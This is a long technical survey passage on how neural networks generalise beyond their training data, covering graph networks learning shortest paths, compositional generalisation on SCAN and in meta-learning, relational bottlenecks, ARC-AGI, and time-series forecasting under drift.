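One task was to find the difference between the highest and lowest values in a set. A fully connected network got 9% of test cases right and Deep Sets got 96%. When the researchers sorted the objects by value beforehand, the fully connected network got everything right, because it only had to subtract one number from another. Another task was to name the colours of the two objects furthest apart. Deep Sets got 21% right, because it processes objects one at a time and distance depends on two objects. Graph networks got more than 90% right.

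On a shortest-path game with unknown costs, graph networks reached 94% accuracy with four rounds of messages and 95% with seven. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the four-round network's accuracy by 23%, but raised Deep Sets' accuracy by only 0.2%. Alignment reduces the training data needed for new problems similar to the training ones, as these experiments show, but it is not enough for larger problems.

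### Outside the training range

In a second paper, *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, the same six researchers (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network can fit a curve within its training range, but outside that range its output soon becomes a straight line in any direction away from the origin. If it learns $y = x^2$ perfectly between −1 and 1, then continues with the slope it had at $x = 1$, it will predict 9 at $x = 5$, where the correct answer is 25.

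For very wide two-layer networks, they prove that the slope approaches a constant, and that its difference from that constant shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$ at distance $t$. They also fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions beyond the training data, across more than 2,000 combinations of tasks and settings. Over 96% of the fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means a perfect line.

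Such a network can therefore extrapolate a linear function such as $d(u) + w(u,v)$ if the training data vary in every direction. It cannot extrapolate most curved functions, including the exponential that a sum would need. Xu and colleagues conclude that a graph network can extrapolate if its architecture or inputs already contain the non-linear steps, so that its modules only need to learn nearly linear ones.

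They tested this on shortest paths. The training graphs had 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5, and the test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths of up to 10. Networks that took minima extrapolated well, but those that took sums did not. The choice mattered much less on graphs similar to the training ones, so an ordinary test set would largely have hidden the difference.

The non-linear step can also be built into the inputs. Graph networks trained to predict the motion of stars failed on unfamiliar masses and distances. They did better when each edge carried the other star's mass divided by the appropriate power of the distance between the two. This adds no information, but the network then only has to learn nearly linear functions.

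Even with the right architecture, the networks' errors depended on the graphs used for training. When the task was to find the largest number of neighbours of any node, networks with a built-in maximum had higher errors after training only on graphs whose nodes all had the same number of neighbours. On such graphs, the largest number is also the smallest and the average. For shortest paths, errors were highest when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

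Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, prove that a few small training graphs can be enough for a network to generalise to graphs of any size. Their networks take minima, and the training loss includes a penalty for each non-zero weight. Carrying out $K$ rounds of Bellman–Ford takes at least $mL + mK + K$ non-zero weights, where $L$ is the number of message-passing layers and $m$ the number of layers in each module. With two rounds, two message-passing layers and two-layer modules, the minimum is ten. A network that fits the chosen graphs with so few weights can only be carrying out Bellman–Ford. If a network's loss is within a small $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible value, its outputs on any graph are within a factor of $1 \pm M\epsilon$ of the correct ones, where $M$ is the number of nodes in the training set that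 the source can reach.

Nerem and colleagues report that gradient descent finds such solutions in practice, using a penalty on the size of the weights instead of their number. The guarantee holds for graphs of any size but only for $K$ rounds, so it doesn't cover paths with more than $K$ edges. The earlier shortest-path experiment had a similar limit, since its networks passed messages only three times and the paths didn't get longer as the graphs got larger.

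### Thirty textbook algorithms

CLRS-30 is the standard benchmark for this kind of generalisation. It covers thirty textbook algorithms, including sorting, searching and shortest paths. Networks train on inputs with at most 16 items and are tested on inputs with 64. Some also train on hints, which are the algorithm's correct intermediate states. *FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) compares its own network with earlier ones.

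| Network | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RANR | Graph network | 75.8% |
| Triplet-GMPNN | Graph network | 80.0% |
| G-ForgetNet | Graph network | 82.9% |
| RT | Graph transformer | 66.2% |
| Edge Transformer | Graph transformer | 80.1% |
| FloydNet | Attention over pairs | 96.6% |

A graph transformer lets every node exchange information with every other node through attention. The two transformers did no better than the graph networks on this benchmark.

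FloydNet stores a vector for every ordered pair of nodes instead of one for each node. It updates the pair $(i,k)$ by combining the vectors for $(i,j)$ and $(j,k)$ over every possible middle node $j$. This resembles the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest path between every pair of nodes by testing routes through intermediate ones. Edge Transformer also stores a vector for each pair, so this feature alone does not explain FloydNet's lead. FloydNet was also trained to find the shortest round trip through up to 100 cities. On problems with 101 to 200 cities and random distances, it found an optimal route in 99.8% of cases when allowed ten attempts, while a standard heuristic found one in 38.8%.

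A network with similar pair vectors has since scored slightly higher, reaching 97.0% without hints (Mohsenvand, 2026, *Attention at Absolute Zero*). FloydNet's average of 96.6% includes ten results, out of thirty, from runs that used hints. Without hints, it scores 94.8%. Mohsenvand reaches 98.0% by choosing between two versions of the network for each task, but made some of these choices after seeing results. The choices registered in advance give 94.8%.

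### Why ordinary attention fails on larger inputs

The same paper explains why attention has trouble with size. Softmax gives every item some weight, so the correct item's share shrinks as others are added. Suppose its score is 5 points higher than all the rest. Its weight is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + n - 1},$$

which is 91% with $n = 16$ items but only 3.5% with 4,096. To keep its share, the lead would have to grow with $\log n$. A minimum or maximum does not have this problem, because it ignores every item except the best.

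Networks trained to pick the highest-priority item from small sets can fail badly on much larger ones. After training on sets of at most 16 items, a published softmax network was right on 22.6% of sets of 4,096 items, and the best published method was right on 62.7%. Mohsenvand's network compares priorities directly, counts how many items outrank each one and picks the item with a count of zero. Its accuracy never fell below 99.95%, even on sets of 16,384 items.

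In a replication of the softmax network, replacing the softmax with a maximum after training raised accuracy at 4,096 items only from 17.6% to 36.3%. The network's scores depended slightly on an item's class as well as its priority, with errors of 0.2% to 0.6% of the priority range. These errors hardly matter among 16 items, whose priorities are on average about 6% of the range apart. With 4,096 items, the average gap is about 0.025% of the range, much smaller than the errors.

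Errors can also build up over many steps. Mohsenvand tested networks trained on small graphs on a map of 250 towns, where the furthest town was 63 roads from the source. For each town, the network had to identify the previous town on the shortest route from the source. One version of the network carries real numbers from step to step. After 71 steps, three separately trained copies of this version got 58, 27 and 137 towns right. All their mistakes were on towns at least 27 roads from the source, while no route in training had more than 15 roads.

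A version that passes on only the results of comparisons got all 250 right in every run, but it had much less to learn because the addition and minimum of Bellman–Ford were built in. Its success is further evidence that building in the non-linear step works, but not that a network can discover it. The official CLRS-30 test would not have revealed the difference, because its Bellman–Ford routes are only four to seven edges long.

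### When neighbourhoods change with size

Large graphs can contain kinds of neighbourhood that were absent from the small graphs a model was trained on. In a random graph where each pair of nodes has a 30% chance of an edge, a node has about 13 neighbours if there are 45 nodes and about 45 if there are 150. In *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) prove that this difference can make a graph network fail on large graphs, even on tasks it could solve at every size. If every large graph contains at least one kind of neighbourhood that never occurs in the small ones, there is a network that fits the small graphs perfectly but has an arbitrarily large error on the large ones.

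Counting edges is a simple example. Suppose a network computes $a + b \times (\text{number of neighbours})$ at each node and adds up the results. The correct solution is $a = 0$ and $b = 1/2$, since each edge has two ends. Suppose also that every training graph is a ring, so each node has two neighbours. Any weights with $a + 2b = 1$ then fit perfectly, including $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which counts nodes. On a graph of ten nodes with all 45 possible edges, those weights give 10. The solution with the smallest squared weights, $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.4$, gives 38. Gradient descent ends at a point on the line $a + 2b = 1$ that depends on the random starting weights, and that point has zero probability of being the correct solution. Yehudai and colleagues prove a similar result for one-layer graph networks trained on insufficiently varied graphs.

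Their experiments separate the effect of graph size from that of neighbourhood size. They trained graph models on random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes with an edge probability of 0.3, using labels from another network of the same design, so a perfect solution existed. Errors grew with the size of the test graphs, but much less when they lowered the edge probability to keep the average number of neighbours the same. On test graphs with 100 nodes, the error was lowest at an edge probability of 0.15, which gives each node about as many neighbours as in training.

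They also trained on the smallest half of the graphs in seven real datasets and tested on the largest tenth. The last column of the table shows how much the neighbourhoods differ between small and large graphs, from 0 (the same mixture) to 1 (no overlap).

| Dataset | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs | Difference in neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 56.5% | 41.1% | 1.00 |
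| Twitch (social) | 69.7% | 60.5% | 1.00 |
| IMDB (social) | 63.2% | 55.9% | 0.99 |
| Proteins | 75.4% | 76.0% | 0.48 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 75.5% | 65.9% | 0.16 |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 78.4% | 68.9% | 0.16 |
| D&D (proteins) | 71.1% | 76.3% | 0.15 |

Accuracy fell on all three social datasets, as the theory suggests. But it fell by about as much on the two molecular datasets, where the neighbourhoods differ little, and did not fall on Proteins, where they differ more. Unfamiliar neighbourhoods are therefore only part of the explanation. Pretraining the network, without labels, to describe the neighbourhoods in both small and large graphs raised average accuracy on the large graphs from 63.5% to 67.5%.

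Such failures can still occur when a model is trained on an algorithm's intermediate steps. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) reports one in recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from step to step, and identifies it as the kind of solution Yehudai and colleagues describe. The paper also notes that changing the number of neighbours harms some CLRS algorithms but not breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node.

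### Distant nodes and identical-looking graphs

Larger graphs often require information to travel further. In a network with four rounds of messages, a node cannot use information from a node five edges away. Adding rounds creates another problem, called over-squashing, because information from a growing number of distant nodes has to pass through the same few connections. For example, if each node in a tree has two branches, there are 1,024 nodes ten edges from the root. All their information reaches the root through two edges, in vectors of fixed length.

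Attention between all nodes avoids this bottleneck. The next table shows results that Yu and colleagues list for tasks designed to require information from distant nodes. GCN is a simple message-passing network, and GPS is a graph transformer. Higher scores are better, but the tasks do not all use the same measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | GCN | GPS | FloydNet |
|---|---|---|---|
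| Functions of peptides | 0.593 | 0.654 | 0.622 |
| Image regions (PascalVOC) | 0.127 | 0.372 | 0.405 |
| Image regions (COCO) | 0.084 | 0.377 | 0.490 |
| Contacts between atoms | 0.323 | 0.344 | 0.614 |

GPS beat GCN on every task, but the margins varied widely. The networks differ in more than how far they can pass information, so these results do not show how much of the gap comes from over-squashing.

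Message passing also cannot distinguish some graphs, such as a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles. Both graphs have six nodes with two neighbours each, so if the nodes carry no other information, every node receives the same messages in both. The network's output is then the same whatever its weights, and more data or more rounds cannot change that.

The BREC benchmark contains 400 pairs of different graphs chosen to be hard to distinguish in this way. The table shows how many pairs each network told apart and roughly how many node combinations one layer would process on a 64-node graph.

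| Network | Pairs told apart | Combinations for 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing | Under 20% | At most 4,096 |
| Graphormer (graph transformer) | 19.8% | 4,096 |
| FloydNet, vectors for pairs | 67.5% | 262,144 |
| FloydNet, vectors for triples | 95.0% | 16.8 million |
| FloydNet, vectors for groups of four | 99.8% | 1.07 billion |

Graphormer's attention between all nodes gave it little or no advantage here. Storing a vector for each pair of nodes helps because the network can then detect a triangle by checking whether two connected nodes share a neighbour. But computation grows so quickly with graph size that the most discriminating versions are practical only on small graphs.

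Networks that work with pairs also have a provable limit. Mohsenvand trained one to decide whether constraints on yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. When each constraint involved two variables, training on problems with at most 16 variables produced a network that worked on problems with 500, with one error across three training runs. No network of this type can solve the task when the constraints are parity equations, which specify whether the number of yeses among three variables is odd or even. On these, the trained network gave the same answer whether or not a solution existed.

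### When the graph is irrelevant

Sometimes the answer depends only on the features of individual nodes, not on how they are connected. A graph network can ignore the graph by giving messages from neighbouring nodes zero weight. But in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) found that trained networks use the graph even when ignoring it would give better results. They also proved that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a solution that ignores the graph, even with unlimited data. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) offers a related explanation for overfitting. Message passing makes the representations of connected nodes more alike, which can lead the network to rely on patterns specific to the training graphs.

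A network that has learned to use the number of neighbours when it should not may also perform worse on larger graphs, because its answers can change as that number grows. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues found less overfitting on regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours, and proved that networks trained by gradient descent extrapolate within this family. They also used regular graphs to improve performance on real data.

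## Which models cope with new combinations and new rules?

Someone who learns the new verb "to dax" immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Compositional generalisation is this ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Locality and the symmetries of images and molecules do not provide it. Locality lets a network combine the neighbouring words "dax" and "twice", but does not determine what the combination means. Symmetry under shifts helps a network handle a familiar phrase in a new position, but not a new phrase.

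The learner needs a different assumption, that "twice" does the same thing to every verb. Swapping the words "jump" and "walk" in a command should then swap the two actions in the response and change nothing else. Ordinary networks do not have this symmetry under renaming built in, because they learn a separate vector for each word.

### Learning to jump twice

The best-known test of this ability is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). It contains 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump left" means turning left and then jumping. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks. The table shows the best accuracy on each test.

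| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

On a random split, one network got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands, so the networks were good at recombining familiar phrases. The action for "turn left" also occurs in the responses to commands such as "walk left", so the networks had plenty of evidence about how it combines with other actions. They had no such evidence for the jumping action, which occurred only with "jump" by itself. In one trained network, the vector for "run" was close to the one for "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73 (1 means the same direction), but the closest match to "jump"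 had a similarity of only 0.15, so the network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs.

Adding examples of combinations helped only gradually. With 8 different combinations containing "jump" in the training data, the best network got 38% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88%. Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One carried out "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left".

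*Jump to better conclusions*, a 2018 response to this work, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni also concede that if "jump" appears only by itself in training, a network may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. But the slow improvement with extra examples suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

A program that contains SCAN's grammar gets every command right, but someone has to supply the grammar. Other researchers built in weaker assumptions. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, gave a network separate pathways for how words combine and what they mean, and it generalised substantially better than other recurrent networks. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks also did better than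 recurrent ones, but that their errors followed no clear pattern, which suggests that they had not fully learned any of the rules.

### Training on thousands of invented languages

In a later paper, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni kept a standard architecture and changed the training. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. Their transformer had 1.4 million parameters and trained on 100,000 tasks, each with its own invented language. In each task it received 14 examples and had to follow new instructions in the same language.

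In one such language, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Putting "blicket" between two words makes their colours alternate, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green. Putting "kiki" between two phrases reverses their order, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" means blue, green, red, green. The words change meaning from one task to the next, so the network has to work out their meanings from the examples rather than recall them.

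People got 80.7% of the new instructions in this language right. The transformer got 82.4% right when it sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities, and its best training run got them all right when it always gave its most probable answer. A symbolic model given the correct grammar and a tendency to make human-like mistakes predicted people's answers about as well as the transformer did.

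Lake and Baroni adapted the method to SCAN and to COGS, a benchmark for translating English sentences into logical formulas, by randomly exchanging word meanings between tasks. The table shows error rates for the same transformer with and without meta-learning.

| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, combinations with "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
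| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The improvement must come from the training procedure, because the architecture is the same in both columns. Exchanging word meanings is in effect data augmentation for the renaming symmetry. It does not make sentences longer or give them a new structure, which explains why the meta-trained transformer got every answer wrong on SCAN's long commands and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

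### Correct parts, incorrect whole

Lake and Baroni expected meta-learning to work only on tasks similar to those used in training. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found that it can fail on those tasks too. Their replication of the transformer reached 95.2% on the original validation tasks. However, 178 of the 200 grammars in those tasks used a combination of rule forms that had already occurred in training, so the tasks mostly tested new words in familiar structures. In their own tests, accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word instructions to 64.5% on eight-word instructions, although training included both lengths.

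The most informative test used two functions, $f$, which reverses the order of its arguments, and $g$, which keeps it. The examples demonstrated both functions and both ways of combining two of them. The transformer then had to follow instructions that chained $f$, $g$ and $f$. When Willkomm and colleagues asked for the inner part and the outer step separately, it got both right in 98.8% of cases, but it never got the whole chain right. About 80% of the time, it gave the correct answer for a chain of three $f$s instead. For the chain $g$, $f$, $g$, it got both parts right every time but the whole chain right in 2.6% of cases.

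These failures are strong evidence that the network had not learned to apply rules in general, since the lengths and rule forms were all familiar. The failures don't show that the network is less human-like than Lake and Baroni claimed, because nobody has measured how well people do on the same chains.

*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended the method to puzzles about moving and changing shapes, and found a similar dependence on practised combinations. According to Willkomm and colleagues, accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21% when the training tasks no longer included examples that combined two steps.

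### Passing on only comparisons

Meta-learning teaches a network not to rely on particular symbols by changing them constantly. An architecture can have the same effect by hiding the symbols from the part of the network that learns the rule. In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) use the term relational bottleneck for any mechanism that passes on only relations between items. A common choice is the dot product of their vectors:

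$$R_{ij} = \phi(x_i) \cdot \phi(x_j),$$

where the encoder $\phi$ turns each item into a vector.

Suppose the encoder turns a picture of a dog into $(1, 0)$ and a picture of a cat into $(0.6, 0.8)$. The dot product of each vector with itself is 1, and the dot product of the two is 0.6. The sequences dog, cat, dog and dog, cat, cat then give these similarity matrices:

$$R_{ABA} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 1 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R_{ABB} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

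If a plane becomes $(0, 1)$ and a car becomes $(0.8, 0.6)$, the sequence plane, car, plane also gives $R_{ABA}$. The rest of the network receives only the matrix, so it must treat this sequence exactly like dog, cat, dog, even if no plane or car appeared in training. With real encodings, the similarities rarely match exactly. If a plane and a car had a similarity of 0.3, the network would need to have learned to treat both 0.3 and 0.6 as "different".

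*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced an early network of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN). It stores each image's vector in memory with a label it generates itself. When a new image arrives, the ESBN compares it with the stored images and retrieves the labels of the closest matches. The part that learns the rule receives these labels and a measure of how close each match was, but never the images.

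The tasks used images of 100 written characters, and the test problems contained only characters absent from training. The table shows the hardest version of each task.

| Task | Characters in training | Training problems | ESBN | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two characters the same? | 2 | 4 | 100% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Which pair matches the first pair in being same or different? | 5 | 480 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 50% |
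| Which of three characters is missing from the second row? | 5 | 360 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 25% |
| Which character completes the pattern (ABA, ABB or AAA)? | 5 | 8,640 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 25% |

The transformer needed more variety in training, reaching between 92% and 99% on the last three tasks with 15 characters and 10,000 training problems. The ESBN also needed only 100 to 200 weight updates to train, compared with thousands or tens of thousands for the other networks.

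These results depend on both the bottleneck and a normalisation step that rescales each image's vector relative to the other images in the same problem. Without this step, the ESBN's accuracy on the missing-character task fell from 99.7% to 62.0%, and it did no better than chance on the first two tasks. The transformer in the table has the same normalisation, so the comparison is still fair.

### When comparisons are not enough

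Kerg and colleagues (2022) reduced the idea to its simplest form in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*. Their model, CoRelNet, computes the similarity matrix, applies a softmax to each row and passes the result to a small fully connected network. They trained CoRelNet and a transformer on puzzles made of simple shapes and tested both on unfamiliar shapes.

| Task | CoRelNet | Transformer |
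|---|---|---|
| Do two rows follow the same pattern? | 97.7% | 50.3% |
| Does the top object also occur in the bottom row? | 96.2% | 95.9% |
| Do two objects share their colour, their shape, both or neither? | 47.2% | 89.1% |

On the first task, the transformer did no better than guessing. On the last task, CoRelNet did much worse than the transformer, probably because it has only one similarity score for each pair of objects. A pair that matches only in colour can therefore have the same score as a pair that matches only in shape. So the prior that helps on one task is misspecified for another, even though both seem to be about sameness.

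Two further experiments show that the prior has to be strict. When Kerg and colleagues passed on the items' vectors along with the similarities, accuracy on unfamiliar objects fell, because the network could again rely on details of the training objects. Accuracy also fell when they let the network learn a separate transformation for each side of the comparison. The ordinary dot product is a special case of this more flexible version, but the network did not learn it during training.

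The encoder can also undermine the bottleneck. When the objects had coloured backgrounds irrelevant to the task, the networks had to learn to ignore the colour before making comparisons. This was difficult and often required a strong penalty on the size of the encodings.

### Rules over unseen symbols in ordinary transformers

Transformers already compute dot products between items, but they use them to decide how to mix information rather than passing on only the dot products. In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) analyse when this is enough to generalise to new symbols. They define tasks by templates, in which Greek letters stand for any symbol. The template $\alpha\alpha$ covers all pairs of equal symbols, and $\alpha\beta$ covers all pairs of different ones. A network might train on AA, BB, AB and BA and then have to label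 CC as "same" and CD as "different".

A standard fully connected network fails at this however much data it has. It has separate weights for each symbol at each position. If C and D never appear in training, swapping them in only the second position leaves the training data unchanged but turns CC into CD. The starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for both symbols, so the trained network is exactly as likely to answer "same" for CD as for CC. Li and colleagues used the same kind of argument for rotated images.

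For transformers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + C\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ sets the probability that the bound fails, and $\rho$ measures the diversity of the symbols. If the commonest symbol appears in one example in 50, $\rho$ is 50. More examples with the same few symbols shrink only the first term. To make the second term ten times smaller, the data must be 100 times more diverse. The proof covers a very wide transformer with one attention layer in which only the final layer trains. In experiments, transformers with all their layers trained also learned to handle unseen symbols as the data grew, but they needed a surprising amount of it for such simple rules.

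The proof suggested a small change to the attention score between items $i$ and $j$:

$$x_i^\top W x_j \quad\longrightarrow\quad x_i^\top W x_j + a\, x_i^\top x_j .$$

The added term is the plain similarity between the two items, and the network learns its strength $a$. This one extra number per attention head cut the data needed about tenfold on several template tasks. The prior is soft because it makes comparison easy without discarding anything else, and training can set $a$ to zero where comparisons do not help.

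A second change lets a transformer copy symbols that were absent from training. A transformer with large vectors can fail at this because each training step adjusts the weights only along the directions of symbols in the training data, and in a space with many dimensions an unseen symbol's vector is almost perpendicular to all of them. The change adds a learned multiple of the identity matrix to the weights that carry information from one item to another. This solves the problem because the identity matrix copies any vector.

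The two changes together add 288 parameters to the 117 million of GPT-2, an early language model. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, the changes lowered its perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. The relative improvement was about twice as large on the small collection, as expected from a useful prior, but two datasets are weak evidence for a trend.

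### ARC-AGI and small recursive networks

The tasks so far each test one or a few rules. ARC-AGI is a larger test, in which each puzzle has its own rule. The solver receives a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

A very small network did surprisingly well on it. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as GPT-2. It keeps a draft answer $y$ and a working state $z$ for each puzzle $x$. The network first updates $z$ several times using $x$, $y$ and $z$, then uses the result to improve $y$. It repeats this cycle up to 16 times with the same weights. TRM thus shares weights across steps of a computation instead of positions in an image. This design assumes that repeatedly correcting a draft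 can lead to the answer.

TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the organisation that runs the benchmark. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM simplifies an earlier network, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had separate parts working at different speeds. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes later analyses that attribute most of the earlier network's success to repeated computation rather than to its hierarchy. TRM's results support this conclusion, since it does as well or better with a single network.

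*Universal Reasoning Model* notes that large pretrained models do better on ARC-AGI puzzles when they temporarily update their weights on each puzzle's examples than when they only receive the examples as input. Networks that treat the puzzles as images and use standard visual priors are also competitive, particularly in ensembles with extra computation at test time. Several different priors can therefore work on ARC-AGI, and the evidence does not show that recursion is the best.

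AI systems have since scored well above the 2025 results on ARC-AGI-2. The official leaderboard lists a human score of 100%, but the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that a fairer figure is about 53% and reports that AI has passed it.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces fixed puzzles with unfamiliar interactive environments that an agent must adapt to as it acts. In July 2026, a system called Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho is built around a large model that handles both images and text. It can plan its moves with a program that simulates the game, after testing that program by trying to prove it wrong. Another entry, Retrodict, requires any proposed rule to reproduce everything recorded so far before the agent makes more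 moves. Both systems use explicit rules, but they work them out during the game instead of having a designer build them into the architecture.

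## What happens when the patterns change over time?

A forecasting model learns from the past and has to work in a future that may be different. As with other distribution shifts, the inputs can take new values under the same law, or the law itself can change. One quantity can also start or stop influencing another.

Suppose a shop's weekly sales follow the rule

$$x_{t+1} = c + a\,x_t ,$$

with $c = 5$ and $a = 0.5$. Without noise, sales settle at 10, and half of any departure from that level remains a week later.

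An advertisement raises sales to 30, outside the training range of 5 to 15. The rule gives 20 for the following week. A model that assumes a straight line predicts this correctly, but one that copies what followed the most similar past week, when sales were 15, predicts 12.5.

Suppose the shop moves to a busier street and $c$ rises to 10, so sales settle at 20. A model that keeps both old numbers then predicts 15 every week. A model with $a = 0.5$ built in can work out the new $c$ from a single pair of weeks. A model that has to learn both numbers again cannot do so once sales have settled, because every week is the same. Now suppose $a$ had changed instead, from 0.5 to 0.8, so that sales settle at 25. The model with $a = 0.5$ built in infers that $c = 12.5$, which fits perfectly until something disturbs sales. If they jump to 35, it predicts 30 for the next week instead of the correct 33.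 A prior that helps while the thing it encodes stays constant therefore hurts when that thing changes, although with only a few noisy weeks of new data, the model might still be below its crossover size.

Interactions between businesses can change over time. Suppose a café opens next door to a shop and the café's customers start visiting the shop. A model that uses only the shop's own past sales cannot represent this effect, however much data it has. Including the sales of every business in town would let the model represent it, but would also give the model many more parameters to estimate.

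### One series at a time or all together

Forecasters face this last choice whenever they have many related series, such as the hourly electricity use of 321 customers. A joint model predicts each customer's use from everyone's history. A more restricted model uses only that customer's own history, with the same weights for all customers. To predict 48 hours from the previous 96, a restricted linear model needs 4,608 weights, while a joint one needs about 475 million.

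*The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* (Han, Ye and Zhan, 2023) compared the two options on nine standard datasets with seven algorithms. Treating the series separately lowered the mean squared error by more than 10% in 95 of 120 comparisons and raised it by more than 10% in nine. The table shows this error for two of the algorithms when they predict 48 steps ahead (24 for influenza).

| Dataset | Linear, joint | Linear, separate | Transformer, joint | Transformer, separate |
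|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.442 | 0.195 | 0.250 | 0.185 |
| Power transformers (ETTh2) | 0.711 | 0.226 | 1.031 | 0.274 |
| Exchange rates | 0.119 | 0.051 | 0.511 | 0.101 |
| Weather | 0.142 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.168 |
| Influenza | 2.343 | 2.847 | 5.309 | 4.307 |

Han and colleagues attribute the difference to drift. They measured each series' autocorrelation, its correlation with its own earlier values, and found that it often changed a lot between the training and test periods. The best separate linear model depends only on the average autocorrelation across all series, where many of these changes cancel out. In the electricity data, this average changed 500 times less than the autocorrelation of the series that changed most. The best joint model depends on the autocorrelation of every series and the correlations between every pair.

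They also split the error on the test data into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \underbrace{(\text{error} - \text{lowest possible error})}_{\text{lack of robustness}} + \underbrace{\text{lowest possible error}}_{\text{lack of capacity}} .$$

The lowest possible error is that of a linear model fitted to the test data. It was always lower for the joint model, which can represent everything the separate one can and more. But the first part was usually much larger for the joint model and outweighed this advantage on every dataset except Weather. That dataset contains measurements such as temperature and humidity, whose physical relations probably change little.

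The first part also includes ordinary overfitting. A model with 475 million weights and 26,304 hours of data would fit the test period badly even if nothing had changed. These results support the restricted choice on most of these datasets but don't show how much of its advantage comes from drift. Simulated series with and without drift could separate the effects of overfitting and drift.

A joint model can also become more robust. Han and colleagues subtracted the latest value of each series from its history, trained the model to predict the change from that value, and penalised large weights. Like the model that re-estimates $c$, it adapts when a series moves to a new level. With a well-chosen penalty, it usually beat both alternatives. On exchange rates, the linear model's error fell to 0.042, but on ETTh2 the separate model still had a slightly lower error (0.226 against 0.239).

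These findings help explain an earlier dispute. Zeng and colleagues reported in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022) that a simple linear model outperformed the best forecasting transformers of the time. Han and colleagues point out that the linear model treated the series separately while the transformers modelled them jointly, so the comparison changed both the type of model and the way the series were handled. When both models treat the series separately, the transformer is slightly better on electricity use and the linear model is better on ETTh2. *A Systematic Review for Transformer-based Long-term Series Forecasting* (2023) concluded that transformers were far from obsolete in forecasting, but that public datasets were too small for large-scale pretraining.

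### Pretrained forecasting models

Developers have since assembled much larger collections. A pretrained forecasting model, or time series foundation model, learns from many series in many fields, then forecasts a new one from its recent history without changing its weights. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three such models with older methods on GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark. All three had lower error than every statistical method and every separately trained neural network listed.

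The test data may not have been new to these models, because benchmarks and pretraining collections often draw on the same public archives. *TS-ICL* (2026) reports that the pretraining data overlap with 28% of the tasks in another benchmark, fev-bench, for Moirai 2.0, 10% for TimesFM 2.5 and at most 1% for several other models. Leakage can also be indirect, as when a model trained on a city's bus journeys has to forecast metro journeys for the same dates (*TS-Arena*, 2025).

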